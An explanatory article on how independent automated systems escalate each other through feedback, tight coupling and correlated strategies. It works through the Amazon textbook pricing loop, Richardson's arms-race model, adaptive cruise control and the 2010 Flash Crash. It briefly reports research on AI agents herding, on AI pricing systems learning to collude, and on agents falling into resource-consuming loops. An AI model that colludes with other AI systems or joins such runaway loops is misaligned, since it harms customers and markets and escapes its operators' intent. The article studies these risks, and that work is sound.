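# How Independent Automated Systems Escalate Each Other: Feedback, Tight Coupling and Correlated Strategies

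## What is emergent escalation among automated systems?

Emergent escalation occurs when automated systems, by responding to each other, act with increasing intensity that none of their designers intended. Prices, waves of sell orders, loads on power lines and military alert levels can all escalate this way. Automated systems increasingly act on one another's output, as when a pricing program changes its price in response to a rival's or an AI agent answers a message from another agent. Control engineers, economists and sociologists of accidents have studied versions of the problem for decades, and researchers have recently begun to study it in experiments with groups of AI agents.

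In a small, well-documented case from April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) followed the listings and described the pattern in a blog post that circulated as *Algorithmic traders gone wild*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

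Multiplying the two factors gives 1.2684, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and they doubled in just under three days. If bordeebook's price starts at P, it is P × 1.2684ⁿ after n rounds. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which allows ten rounds. Starting from the first price, ten rounds give the last price almost to the dollar. The intermediate values below are calculated from the two factors.

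| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 8 | 11.59 | 14.73 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. The climb then resumed, and *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported that the price had reached $237.19 by 23 April. That figure does not fit the earlier sequence, so somebody may have changed a rule, but resetting the price had evidently not removed the loop.

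Each rule had a sensible commercial purpose. Profnath presumably owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have bought the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and neither price rises any further.

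### Feedback, loop gain and shared signals

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as part of its input. When bordeebook's price went up, profnath's program raised its own price in response, and bordeebook then marked up that new price. This was positive feedback because each increase led to another. "Positive" refers to the direction of the change and doesn't imply approval. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

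Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. The disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The Amazon loop had a gain of 1.268. If bordeebook had added 0.1 percent to profnath's price instead of 27 percent, the gain would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly. The gain passes 1 at a markup of about 0.17 percent, so almost anyone hoping to resell profnath's copy at a profit would have made the prices rise. When events trigger more events, as when trades set off other trades, the corresponding figure is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

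Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce it from the individual parts. They treat feedback as necessary but not sufficient for emergence. They also call a system unstable if the information passing between the parts and the whole is only reinforcing or only inhibiting, and give a nuclear chain reaction as an example. The Amazon prices fit this description, but reinforcing feedback does not always cause instability. In a loop with a gain of 0.9, each change is only 90% as large as the one before, so the effect shrinks with every pass.

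The two programs never exchanged a message, but each read a public listing. The listed price was a shared signal, which is a piece of data that many systems act on at once, such as a price, a grid frequency or a headline. A price can also depend on the systems that act on it. Bordeebook treated profnath's price as the cost of obtaining a copy, but that price was mostly based on bordeebook's own price from the day before. This two-way influence between beliefs or models about a system and the system's own behaviour is called reflexivity.

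### Tight coupling and complex interactions

Nobody is known to have bought the book, and the episode did little harm beyond some embarrassment. Writers on safety often start from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) to explain why other interactions end in disaster. The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and it describes two properties of dangerous systems.

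Perrow defines tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*). The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists its features: processing cannot be delayed, steps follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies or staff. Automated systems are tightly coupled when the links between them have so little slack or delay that one part's action reaches the others before anyone can step in. A common reason is speed asymmetry, a difference in reaction time between two systems, or between systems and the people who oversee them.

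Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and the reverse. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because one part's failure causes others to fail in ways everyone understands. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another dean can stand in for an absent one. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have handled each of four failures separately, but the failures coincided and much of the core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

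Under this scheme, the Amazon loop was loosely coupled, because each round took a day and either seller could have intervened at any hour. Tight coupling gives people less time to notice a loop growing, but it isn't what makes the loop grow. At a gain of 1.268 per round, a price takes about 51 rounds to rise from $134.97 to $23.7 million, which is 51 days at one round a day or 51 seconds at one round a second.

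Perrow concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign the systems with the greatest catastrophic potential. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, and engineers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts. Their second correction, in a footnote, matters more for emergent escalation. Perrow wrote about failures that combine, but accidents can also happen when every part works and the parts interact unsafely, as with the two pricing programs, which both did exactly what their rules required.

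### Component failure, aggression and collusion

This separates emergent escalation from the failure of a single component, such as a broken sensor, which ends when somebody replaces the part. Eisen remarks that neither Amazon program had a "sanity check" on its prices, and one could call that a missing part. But adding a price ceiling would have limited the climb without removing its cause. The ceiling would have worked as a crude circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when it crosses a limit. With a ceiling of $1,000, the book's price would have climbed to $1,000 and stayed there, still absurdly high.

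Emergent escalation differs from deliberate aggression, in which an aggressor raises the stakes to win something. Neither bookseller wanted a price in the millions, and one of them, profnath, cut it. The distinction is less clear between rivals who do mean each other harm, because their systems can also escalate each other. Their escalation is emergent to the extent that it goes beyond what either side intended.

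Collusion is easier to confuse with emergent escalation, since it too can raise prices without anyone having planned it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and note that programs may learn that colluding is profitable. They cite German petrol stations, where adopting adaptive pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent in non-monopoly markets generally. Intent therefore cannot distinguish collusion from escalation, and a better test is who gains. Colluding sellers profit by holding prices at a level that customers still pay. Hammond and colleagues mention the Amazon book in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, but the example fits poorly there because neither seller earned anything from pricing the textbook at $23.7 million.

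### Why testing each system alone misses the loop

Loop gain is the product of both sellers' price multipliers, so testing profnath's rule against fixed prices cannot reveal it, however many prices the tester tries. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, and that a system may work as intended locally while contributing to harm globally.

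*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) shows how large the gap can be. In the experiment, 168,480 agents built on 13 large language models were given a list of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. The rest were divided into 16 separate "worlds" of 720, where each agent could see how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of those worlds, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

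When agents chose alone, two random halves of the same population favoured nearly the same songs in the same proportions. Once agents saw the counts, parallel runs with the same model and songs produced different winners. When the list ranked songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in isolation did, for all 13 models. Average divergence from independent judgement was about four times the figure for humans in a similar 2006 experiment, and about nine times when the agents saw counts in a random order.

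The comparison with humans is rough because people in the earlier study listened to and downloaded real music. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less susceptible, so the effect may be smaller in more capable models. Neither caveat changes the finding that evaluating the agents separately did not reveal how they would behave together.

Inspecting the code helps only when one codebase contains the whole loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that scanned 6,549 AI agent projects for loops with no stopping limit and found them in 47, typically where a program keeps calling a language model until the answer has the right form. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents deployed with email and chat access also fell into conversational loops that consumed resources. If two companies each own half of such a loop, neither codebase contains the fault. In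 *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) accordingly sort deployments by whether one organisation governs the interacting agents, several govern them under agreed rules, or nobody in particular does. With each step, more of the available controls lie outside the organisation that deployed the agent.

### Reaction, coupling and correlation

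Three things contribute to emergent escalation, and each can do harm without the others. One is reaction, in which a system changes its behaviour because of what another did. The Amazon case was almost entirely reaction, since the two rules involved were different and only loosely linked, and it escalated slowly but went far.

Coupling can cause damage without a feedback loop. When part of a dam gives way, the parts that depend on it fail too, and their failure doesn't need to affect the first part in return. The damage spreads in one direction and stops when no dependent parts are left to fail.

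Correlated strategies are decision rules that lead separate systems to act alike at the same time, whether or not they communicate. If one flawed model underlies a thousand products, they can all make the same mistake at once without any of them observing another. Hammond and colleagues expect this risk to grow if a few similar models power most agents. One measure of correlation is the effective number of decision-makers, which is the number of fully independent actors that would produce the same variation in total behaviour as the actual population. In finance, the related danger is crowding, where many actors hold similar positions or use the same exit rule and so try to exit at the same time.

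Similarity between systems can help them coordinate. In a small driving simulation by Hammond and colleagues, two copies of a model that had the same habits failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 trials. After the researchers trained one copy on American rules for yielding and the other on Indian rules, the pair failed in 31 of 40.

Escalation is worst when correlation, reaction and tight coupling combine. Correlation makes the first push large, the systems' reactions to one another feed it back into the system, and tight coupling leaves no time to interrupt. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment combined reaction with correlation, because every agent in a population ran on the same model. The 2010 Flash Crash combined all three, and the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

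### Destabilising dynamics among AI agents

For AI agents, the fullest classification comes from Hammond and colleagues, who list "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can lead groups of agents to fail. They ask how a group's behaviour changes over time and whether it settles at all, whereas game theorists usually ask where it will settle, for instance at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. These questions are harder to answer when agents learn as they go, because their strategies change too. The pace of that change depends on the learning rate, which is how strongly a system changes its behaviour after each new observation.

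They distinguish five kinds of problem. The first is feedback loops, with the Flash Crash as the main example. The second is cyclic behaviour. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, reliably finds the best policy for a lone agent under modest conditions, but it can cycle endlessly when several agents use it against each other. The third is chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. The fourth is a phase transition, an abrupt change in the whole system's behaviour after a small outside change, such as the arrival of a few new agents. The fifth is distributional shift, which occurs when agents meet conditions unlike those they were trained in, often because the other agents have adapted.

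Only some of this behaviour is escalation. A cycle can repeat indefinitely without growing, and an agent in unfamiliar conditions may just perform badly. Feedback loops are central to escalation, and a phase transition can start one.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. They did have examples of feedback loops, from the stock market and the Amazon book. They also knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had acquired capabilities or goals of its own, but escalation does not require this, since the two pricing programs had no common purpose. The outcomes of the song experiment depended heavily on early choices, as chaotic outcomes do, but the experiment was not chaotic because each population then settled on its early favourites, and a chaotic system never settles.

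## When does a chain of reactions die out, and when does it run away?

In the simplest loop, two systems each respond to the other's last move. Suppose A responds to every move by B with one r times as large, and B responds to every move by A with one s times as large. If A moves by 1, B moves by s, and A then moves by rs. Each round trip multiplies the disturbance by rs, which is called the loop gain, so n round trips multiply it by (rs)ⁿ.

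If both strengths are 0.8, the gain is 0.64, and after ten round trips about 1 percent of the original move is left. If both are 1.1, the gain is 1.21, and ten round trips make the move 6.7 times larger. Only the product of the two strengths matters, as with the two Amazon sellers. If one system doubles every move and the other responds at a strength of 0.4, the gain is 0.8 and the reactions still die out.

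A stable loop can still amplify a good deal before it settles. With both strengths at 0.8, A's successive moves of 1, 0.64, 0.41 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. With both at 0.95, they add up to more than 10.

### Richardson's arms race

Real rivals do not take turns, and their own spending wears on them. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with a continuous version of the loop. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as a pair of equations:

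dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky is the first country's reaction to the second country's arms. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue, the tendency of a country's existing arms to slow further growth. The constant g stands for grievance, which leads the first country to arm even if its rival is unarmed. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the second country.

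The arms levels stop changing at the point where both right-hand sides are zero. Let u and v be the distances of x and y from that point. The grievances then cancel, which leaves du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. A disturbance that grows or shrinks at a constant rate λ has the form e^(λt), and substituting it gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

This equation has two real roots, whose sum is −(a + b) and whose product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, the product is positive, so the roots have the same sign. Their sum is negative, so both roots are negative and every disturbance dies out. If ab < kl, one root is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially.

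The condition is the two-party rule in another form. If y rises by 1 and stays there, x settles k/a higher, and if x rises by 1 and stays there, y settles l/b higher. The loop gain is the product of these responses, kl/ab, which is below 1 exactly when ab > kl. With a and b both equal to 1, disturbances fade if k and l are both 0.8 and eventually grow by about 10 percent per unit of time if both are 1.1. The grievances, g and h, do not affect whether the race runs away, but they do affect where a stable race settles. The first country settles at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), which rises without limit as kl approaches ab.

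The countries in Richardson's model have no budgets, no limit on what they can build and no strategy. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that states in such models make no choices. Richardson more or less conceded the point, writing that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Economists have since added national income to represent a budget, and some have derived similar equations from the strategies of planners who deliberate. Leaving out deliberation may matter less for automated systems, since a fixed pricing rule is also applied without deliberation.

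The model has fitted real arms races poorly. Richardson tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third. Smith reports that most surveys of later work find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

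Even in that case, the result depends on which variables the equation includes. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, describe a 1994 analysis of India and Pakistan that included a separate measure of hostility. Hostility raised spending, while each country's reaction to the other's spending was negative. They also estimated how developing countries reacted to their potential enemies' total spending between 1981 and 1997, allowing the reaction to differ by country. Of 48 reactions, 19 were positive and statistically significant, 5 were negative and significant, and 24 were not significant. They warn that neighbours may raise spending together because the same nearby conflict alarms them all, without reacting to each other. The stability condition is mathematically sound, but these data give little basis for calculating the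 loop gain between two real states.

### More than two systems

Smith notes that the equations for three countries together can be unstable even when the equations for each pair are stable.

To see why, suppose n identical systems each respond to every other system's last move with strength c. When one system moves by 1, each of the other n − 1 systems moves by c, so the total response is (n − 1)c. Those moves draw responses in the same way, so each step multiplies the group's total activity by (n − 1)c. The activity dies out only if (n − 1)c < 1. With two systems, the condition is c < 1, as before. If the moves are separate events and c is the average number that each one triggers in each other system, then (n − 1)c is the branching ratio.

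At c = 0.3, three systems have a multiplier of 0.6 and settle quickly. Four have a multiplier of 0.9 and settle slowly. Five have a multiplier of 1.2, and after ten steps their total activity is about six times its starting level. Each of the five responds to a move with one less than a third as large, so none of them overreacts. Someone who tested them in pairs would measure a gain of only 0.09 per round trip and might reasonably conclude that they were safe.

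If each system adds up its responses to all the others, c must be smaller in a larger group for the reactions to die out. Among 100 systems, it must be below about 1 percent. If each system instead responds to the average move of the others, the multiplier stays the same however many systems there are, so adding one doesn't bring the group closer to instability.

### Corrections that come too late

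Negative feedback can also run away if it corrects too strongly or too late. Let x(t) be an error, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let a controller subtract k times the error at each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

The error shrinks as long as 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so the controller is stable for any gain k between 0 and 2. When the gain is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last.

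Now suppose that the controller uses the previous value of the error:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Trying a solution of the form zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. For gains up to 1/4, both roots lie between 0 and 1 and the error decays. Above 1/4, the roots are complex with size √k, so the error oscillates, and the oscillations grow once k exceeds 1. One step of delay has halved the largest safe gain, and a second would reduce it to about 0.62.

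The table follows an error that jumps from 0 to 1 at step 0.

| Step | k = 1.5, current value | k = 0.5, previous value | k = 1, previous value | k = 1.5, previous value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 1.75 |
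| 6 | 0.02 | −0.13 | 1.00 | 3.63 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −4.44 |

In the last column, the error has already changed sign by step 2, to −0.5, but the controller is still using the value of 1 from step 1. It therefore subtracts another 1.5, pushing the error to −2.

Delay can destabilize an arms race in the same way. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assume that both reaction and fatigue depend on arms levels a time τ earlier. Even when ab > kl, the balance is stable only if τ is below a threshold. They show that this threshold is a third of the value in an earlier analysis.

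For two identical countries, the gap between them, w = x − y, follows dw/dt = −(a + k)·w(t − τ). The gap is corrected after a delay τ, and the system is stable only if (a + k)τ < π/2. With a = 1 and k = 0.8 per year, the delay must be shorter than about ten and a half months. If it is longer, the countries keep overtaking each other by wider and wider margins.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that past a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. Their result shows growing swings around a balance, which is weak support for that conclusion. It also depends on a delay in the fatigue term, which represents each country's restraint. If restraint acts at once and only the reaction to the rival is delayed, no delay can destabilise a race in which ab > kl.

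### Saturation: plateaus and cycles

No physical quantity grows exponentially forever. A factory has a maximum output, and a braking car cannot go slower than a standstill. As a response nears such a limit, it saturates, meaning that a larger input produces little or no extra output. The loop gain for further changes therefore falls towards zero.

With positive feedback and a limit on the size of each move, the moves grow until they level off at the limit. Suppose two systems each answer the other's move with one 1.1 times as large, but neither can make a move larger than 100. A first move of 1 reaches that limit after 25 round trips, and both systems then stay there, long after whatever prompted the first move has gone.

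When correction comes late, the error can cycle. If the unstable controller in the last column of the table can correct by at most 1 per step, the error runs through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats.

In Faria and Martynyuk's model, hostility saturates, so propaganda can raise it only up to a fixed bound. When the delay passes its threshold, the nonlinear part of the model determines whether arms levels settle into a steady cycle or no stable cycle limits the swings, in which case a small error can set off an open conflict. A bound on hostility cannot by itself stop a race in which kl exceeds ab, because the reaction terms ky and lx still have no limit.

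### Cruise control that amplifies braking

Researchers can measure amplification directly in traffic. Each car in a single lane reacts to the car in front and not to the one behind, so the cars form a chain, but the multiplication works as it does in a loop. If every car slows 1.1 times as much as the car ahead, the tenth follower slows 2.6 times as much as the leader. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass backwards, and string unstable if some can grow.

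Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed, or at a chosen gap behind slower traffic. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested it on seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, recording more than 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car drove fixed speed patterns while the test car followed at its shortest or longest gap setting. In some runs the lead car alternated between 55 mph and either 49 or 45 mph. In others it slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds and sped up again.

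The manufacturers' software was a black box, so the researchers fitted a model to the recorded speeds:

acceleration = k₁(gap − G − Tv) + k₂(speed of car ahead − v)

Here v is the car's own speed, G is the gap it would leave at a standstill, and T is the extra gap in seconds. The constants k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The full model also includes a sensor delay, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. All seven cars' models were string unstable at both gap settings.

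That conclusion rested on fitted equations, so the researchers also tested a real platoon. Seven identical cars followed an automated lead car at their shortest gap setting. When the leader braked from 50 to 44 mph, each follower slowed more than the car ahead. The last car slowed by 25 mph, an average amplification of about 23 percent per car. It fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in charge. A simulation with the fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown, so the models may understate the problem.

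If anything, the cars seem to have reacted too weakly. Without the sensor delay, a car that follows this equation damps every disturbance only if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2, and none of the 14 fits reaches 0.9. A car that responds gently to a slowing leader keeps its speed too long and gets too close. It must then drive more slowly than the leader to restore the gap, so the next car faces a bigger slowdown. The delay makes this worse.

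Gunter and colleagues ran the full platoon with only one car model and did not compare cruise control with human drivers, who may amplify braking even more. Cars sold since 2018 may also behave differently. In an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues also found string instability, but moderately long platoons could still damp some disturbances (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, 2019). A string-unstable car can amplify slow changes of speed and smooth out quick ones.

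### Controlled cars that damp traffic waves

Human drivers can produce stop-and-go waves without software. In one experiment, 22 drivers set off evenly spaced around a 260-metre ring and all reached the same speed, but waves soon appeared without any obstacle. Because the cars form a loop, one car can change the gain of the whole loop. If 21 drivers each amplify a wave by 5 percent, together they multiply it by 2.8 per lap, and the wave dies out if the remaining car passes on less than 36 percent of the wave that reaches it.

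*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports three ring experiments with one such car. Its controller reduced the standard deviation of speeds by 80.8, 49.5 and 54.7 percent. Throughput, the number of cars passing per hour, rose by 14.1 and 9.8 percent in the first two experiments. It fell by 2.5 percent in the third, in which the original wave was eliminated but another formed while the controller was running.

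Smoothing traffic is harder on an open highway, because drivers change lanes and nobody knows in advance what speed the smoothed traffic would have. In November 2022 the same research groups, with partners including carmakers, put 100 controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central planner sent target speeds over the mobile network, and a controller in each car combined the target with what the car's own sensors detected.

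Delay was a problem here too. The commercial traffic data typically arrived about three minutes late, and sometimes up to ten, so the planner had to correct for the data's age and combine it with reports that the controlled cars sent every second. Before the test, the team simulated two planners and 12 car controllers in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic, to find a combination that would save fuel in the waves and let more cars through the bottleneck without making free-flowing traffic worse.

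Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of one of the 100 cars during a morning rush hour. Its controller calculated three accelerations and always used the lowest. The first kept the car able to stop safely if the car ahead braked hard. The second brought it towards a target speed, which the controller could take from the planner or estimate by averaging the speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of a wave. The third let it slow as gently as possible when the controller anticipated braking ahead. A car that aims for the average speed lets its gap grow and shrink as the car ahead speeds up and slows down, so it passes on less of the wave.

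Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. Over 1.4 kilometres, the variance in speed was 50 percent lower behind the car than in front of it, and the controller needed only the standard sensors of a Toyota RAV4's cruise control. The comparison covers a single car on one morning, so it cannot show how the whole fleet affected the highway, and traffic ahead of a car can differ from traffic behind it for other reasons. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, where a long line of human drivers had room to build them up again. To keep a road smooth, controlled cars would probably have to be close enough together that each wave is still small when it reaches the next one.

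## What do speed and tight coupling add?

Stop-and-go waves take minutes to build, so a driver or a traffic planner has time to notice them. Trading programs can go round a loop many times before anyone has read the first alert. Suppose a loop multiplies a disturbance by g per cycle, each cycle takes a time τ, and overseers need a time T to notice the problem and act. By then the loop has completed T/τ cycles, and the disturbance has grown by a factor of

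g^(T/τ)

If g is 1.1, τ is 0.1 seconds and T is 10 seconds, the loop completes 100 cycles and the disturbance grows by a factor of about 13,800. With a cycle of one second, it would grow by a factor of only 2.6 in the same time. To keep growth in the faster loop below tenfold, the overseers would have to act within 2.4 seconds.

The gain still determines whether a disturbance grows, and when it is below 1, a faster loop settles sooner. Faster reactions can also stabilise a loop that delay has made unstable, such as the one with controllers that acted on old readings.

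Real loops rarely grow 13,800-fold, because they hit limits first. In the futures market at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash, the fastest traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. A disturbance that began with one contract and grew by 10 percent every tenth of a second would reach that limit in 8.7 seconds, before overseers who needed ten seconds could act. The gain also rises as buyers withdraw, because each sale then moves the price further, and falls as sellers run out of things to sell. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the final size of a crash, but it indicates whether a loop will reach its limits before anyone can intervene.

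### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Markets were already nervous that day about a possible Greek default, and US share prices had fallen by 3 percent during the morning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two US market regulators, later reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. The report, which *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quotes at length, centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically in Chicago.

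At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Journalists identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its selling program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

Other traders absorbed the sales at first. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold few positions for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell by about 3 percent, and SPY fell with them.

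The high-frequency traders then began rapidly passing contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49 percent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

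At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. According to the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), the pause let them supply the missing liquidity, meaning enough orders for others to trade against without moving the price much. When trading resumed, the futures steadied and then rose.

Many individual shares kept falling. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* recounts that shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

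### Which links were feedback and which were coupling?

| Link | How it worked | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume and the selling program | More trading raised the program's target, and its sales added to the volume | Positive feedback |
| Falling prices and buy orders | Traders withdrew as prices fell, so the next sale pushed prices down further | Positive feedback |
| Falling prices and stop-loss orders | A fall set off automatic sales, which deepened the fall | Positive feedback |
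| Futures and shares | Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which carried the fall from Chicago to New York | Tight coupling |
| Sell orders and the remaining bids | Orders with no price limit traded at any price on offer, even one cent | Tight coupling |

The gain of the first loop depends on how much trading each sale caused. If each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading, including the sale itself, the program's next target would rise by 0.09m contracts. The gain therefore exceeds 1 only if m is above about 11, which would require other traders to pass each contract on at least ten times. Kyle's 2014 slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, describe how hot-potato trading sped up the sale in this way.

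The timing fits his description. Over the three preceding days, traders exchanged an average of about 99 E-minis per second. At that rate, a program with a 9 percent share would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. Even at twice the usual volume, it would have needed 70 minutes, but the sale took 19. These figures don't show how much of the extra trading the program itself provoked, so they cannot establish that the gain was above 1. The program's target also depended on a full minute of trading, so the burst in the last 15 seconds could have had only part of its effect before the pause.

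A program that sells in proportion to volume sells more when trading is heavy, on the assumption that the market can absorb more. Hot-potato trading made volume a misleading signal because it increased trading but brought in hardly any new buyers. The regulators warned that volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", in a passage reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010).

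Simulations differ on how much the withdrawal of buyers contributes to a crash. In the model in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), each market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, cancels its offers once price swings pass a personal threshold. Each departure makes the swings worse and drives out the next market maker, which is the model's main source of amplification. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), the simulated traders could not respond to price swings over time, yet a seller modelled on the one in 2010 still used up nearly all the buy orders and caused a crash and recovery. That model did not reproduce the long period of volatility after the real crash, so traders' reactions may explain the aftermath better than the initial fall.

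### The dispute over the cause

By ordinary standards, the fund's sale was too small to cause the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that a sale of that size should have lowered prices by 0.61 percent, and conventional estimates imply only 0.03 percent. Prices actually fell 5.12 percent. They suggest that the speed of the sale explains the difference, though they admit this is speculative. Two earlier sales of similar size had taken five and six hours, about 15 times as long. In one theory of trading, a sale's temporary effect on the price is proportional to its speed, which would make the expected fall about 9 percent, more than the actual fall.

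*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a market that works much like this. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, while selling 220,000 over five minutes lowers it by 9.2 percent. The second sale is 1.8 times as large but 3.7 times as fast, and the price falls 3.5 times as far. This is largely because the model's bargain hunters buy 80 more shares per second for every dollar the price drops below its proper value. A price of about $100 therefore has to fall by $2.50 before they absorb the first sale's 200 shares per second, and by $9.17 before they absorb the second sale's 733. The price recovers once the selling stops.

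A fast enough sale can therefore produce a crash and recovery without any feedback. But in 2010 the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the price turned at 2:45 and the other 40,000 over the next six minutes, while prices were rising. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that traders first took such heavy selling as a sign of terrible news, and that prices recovered when none arrived.

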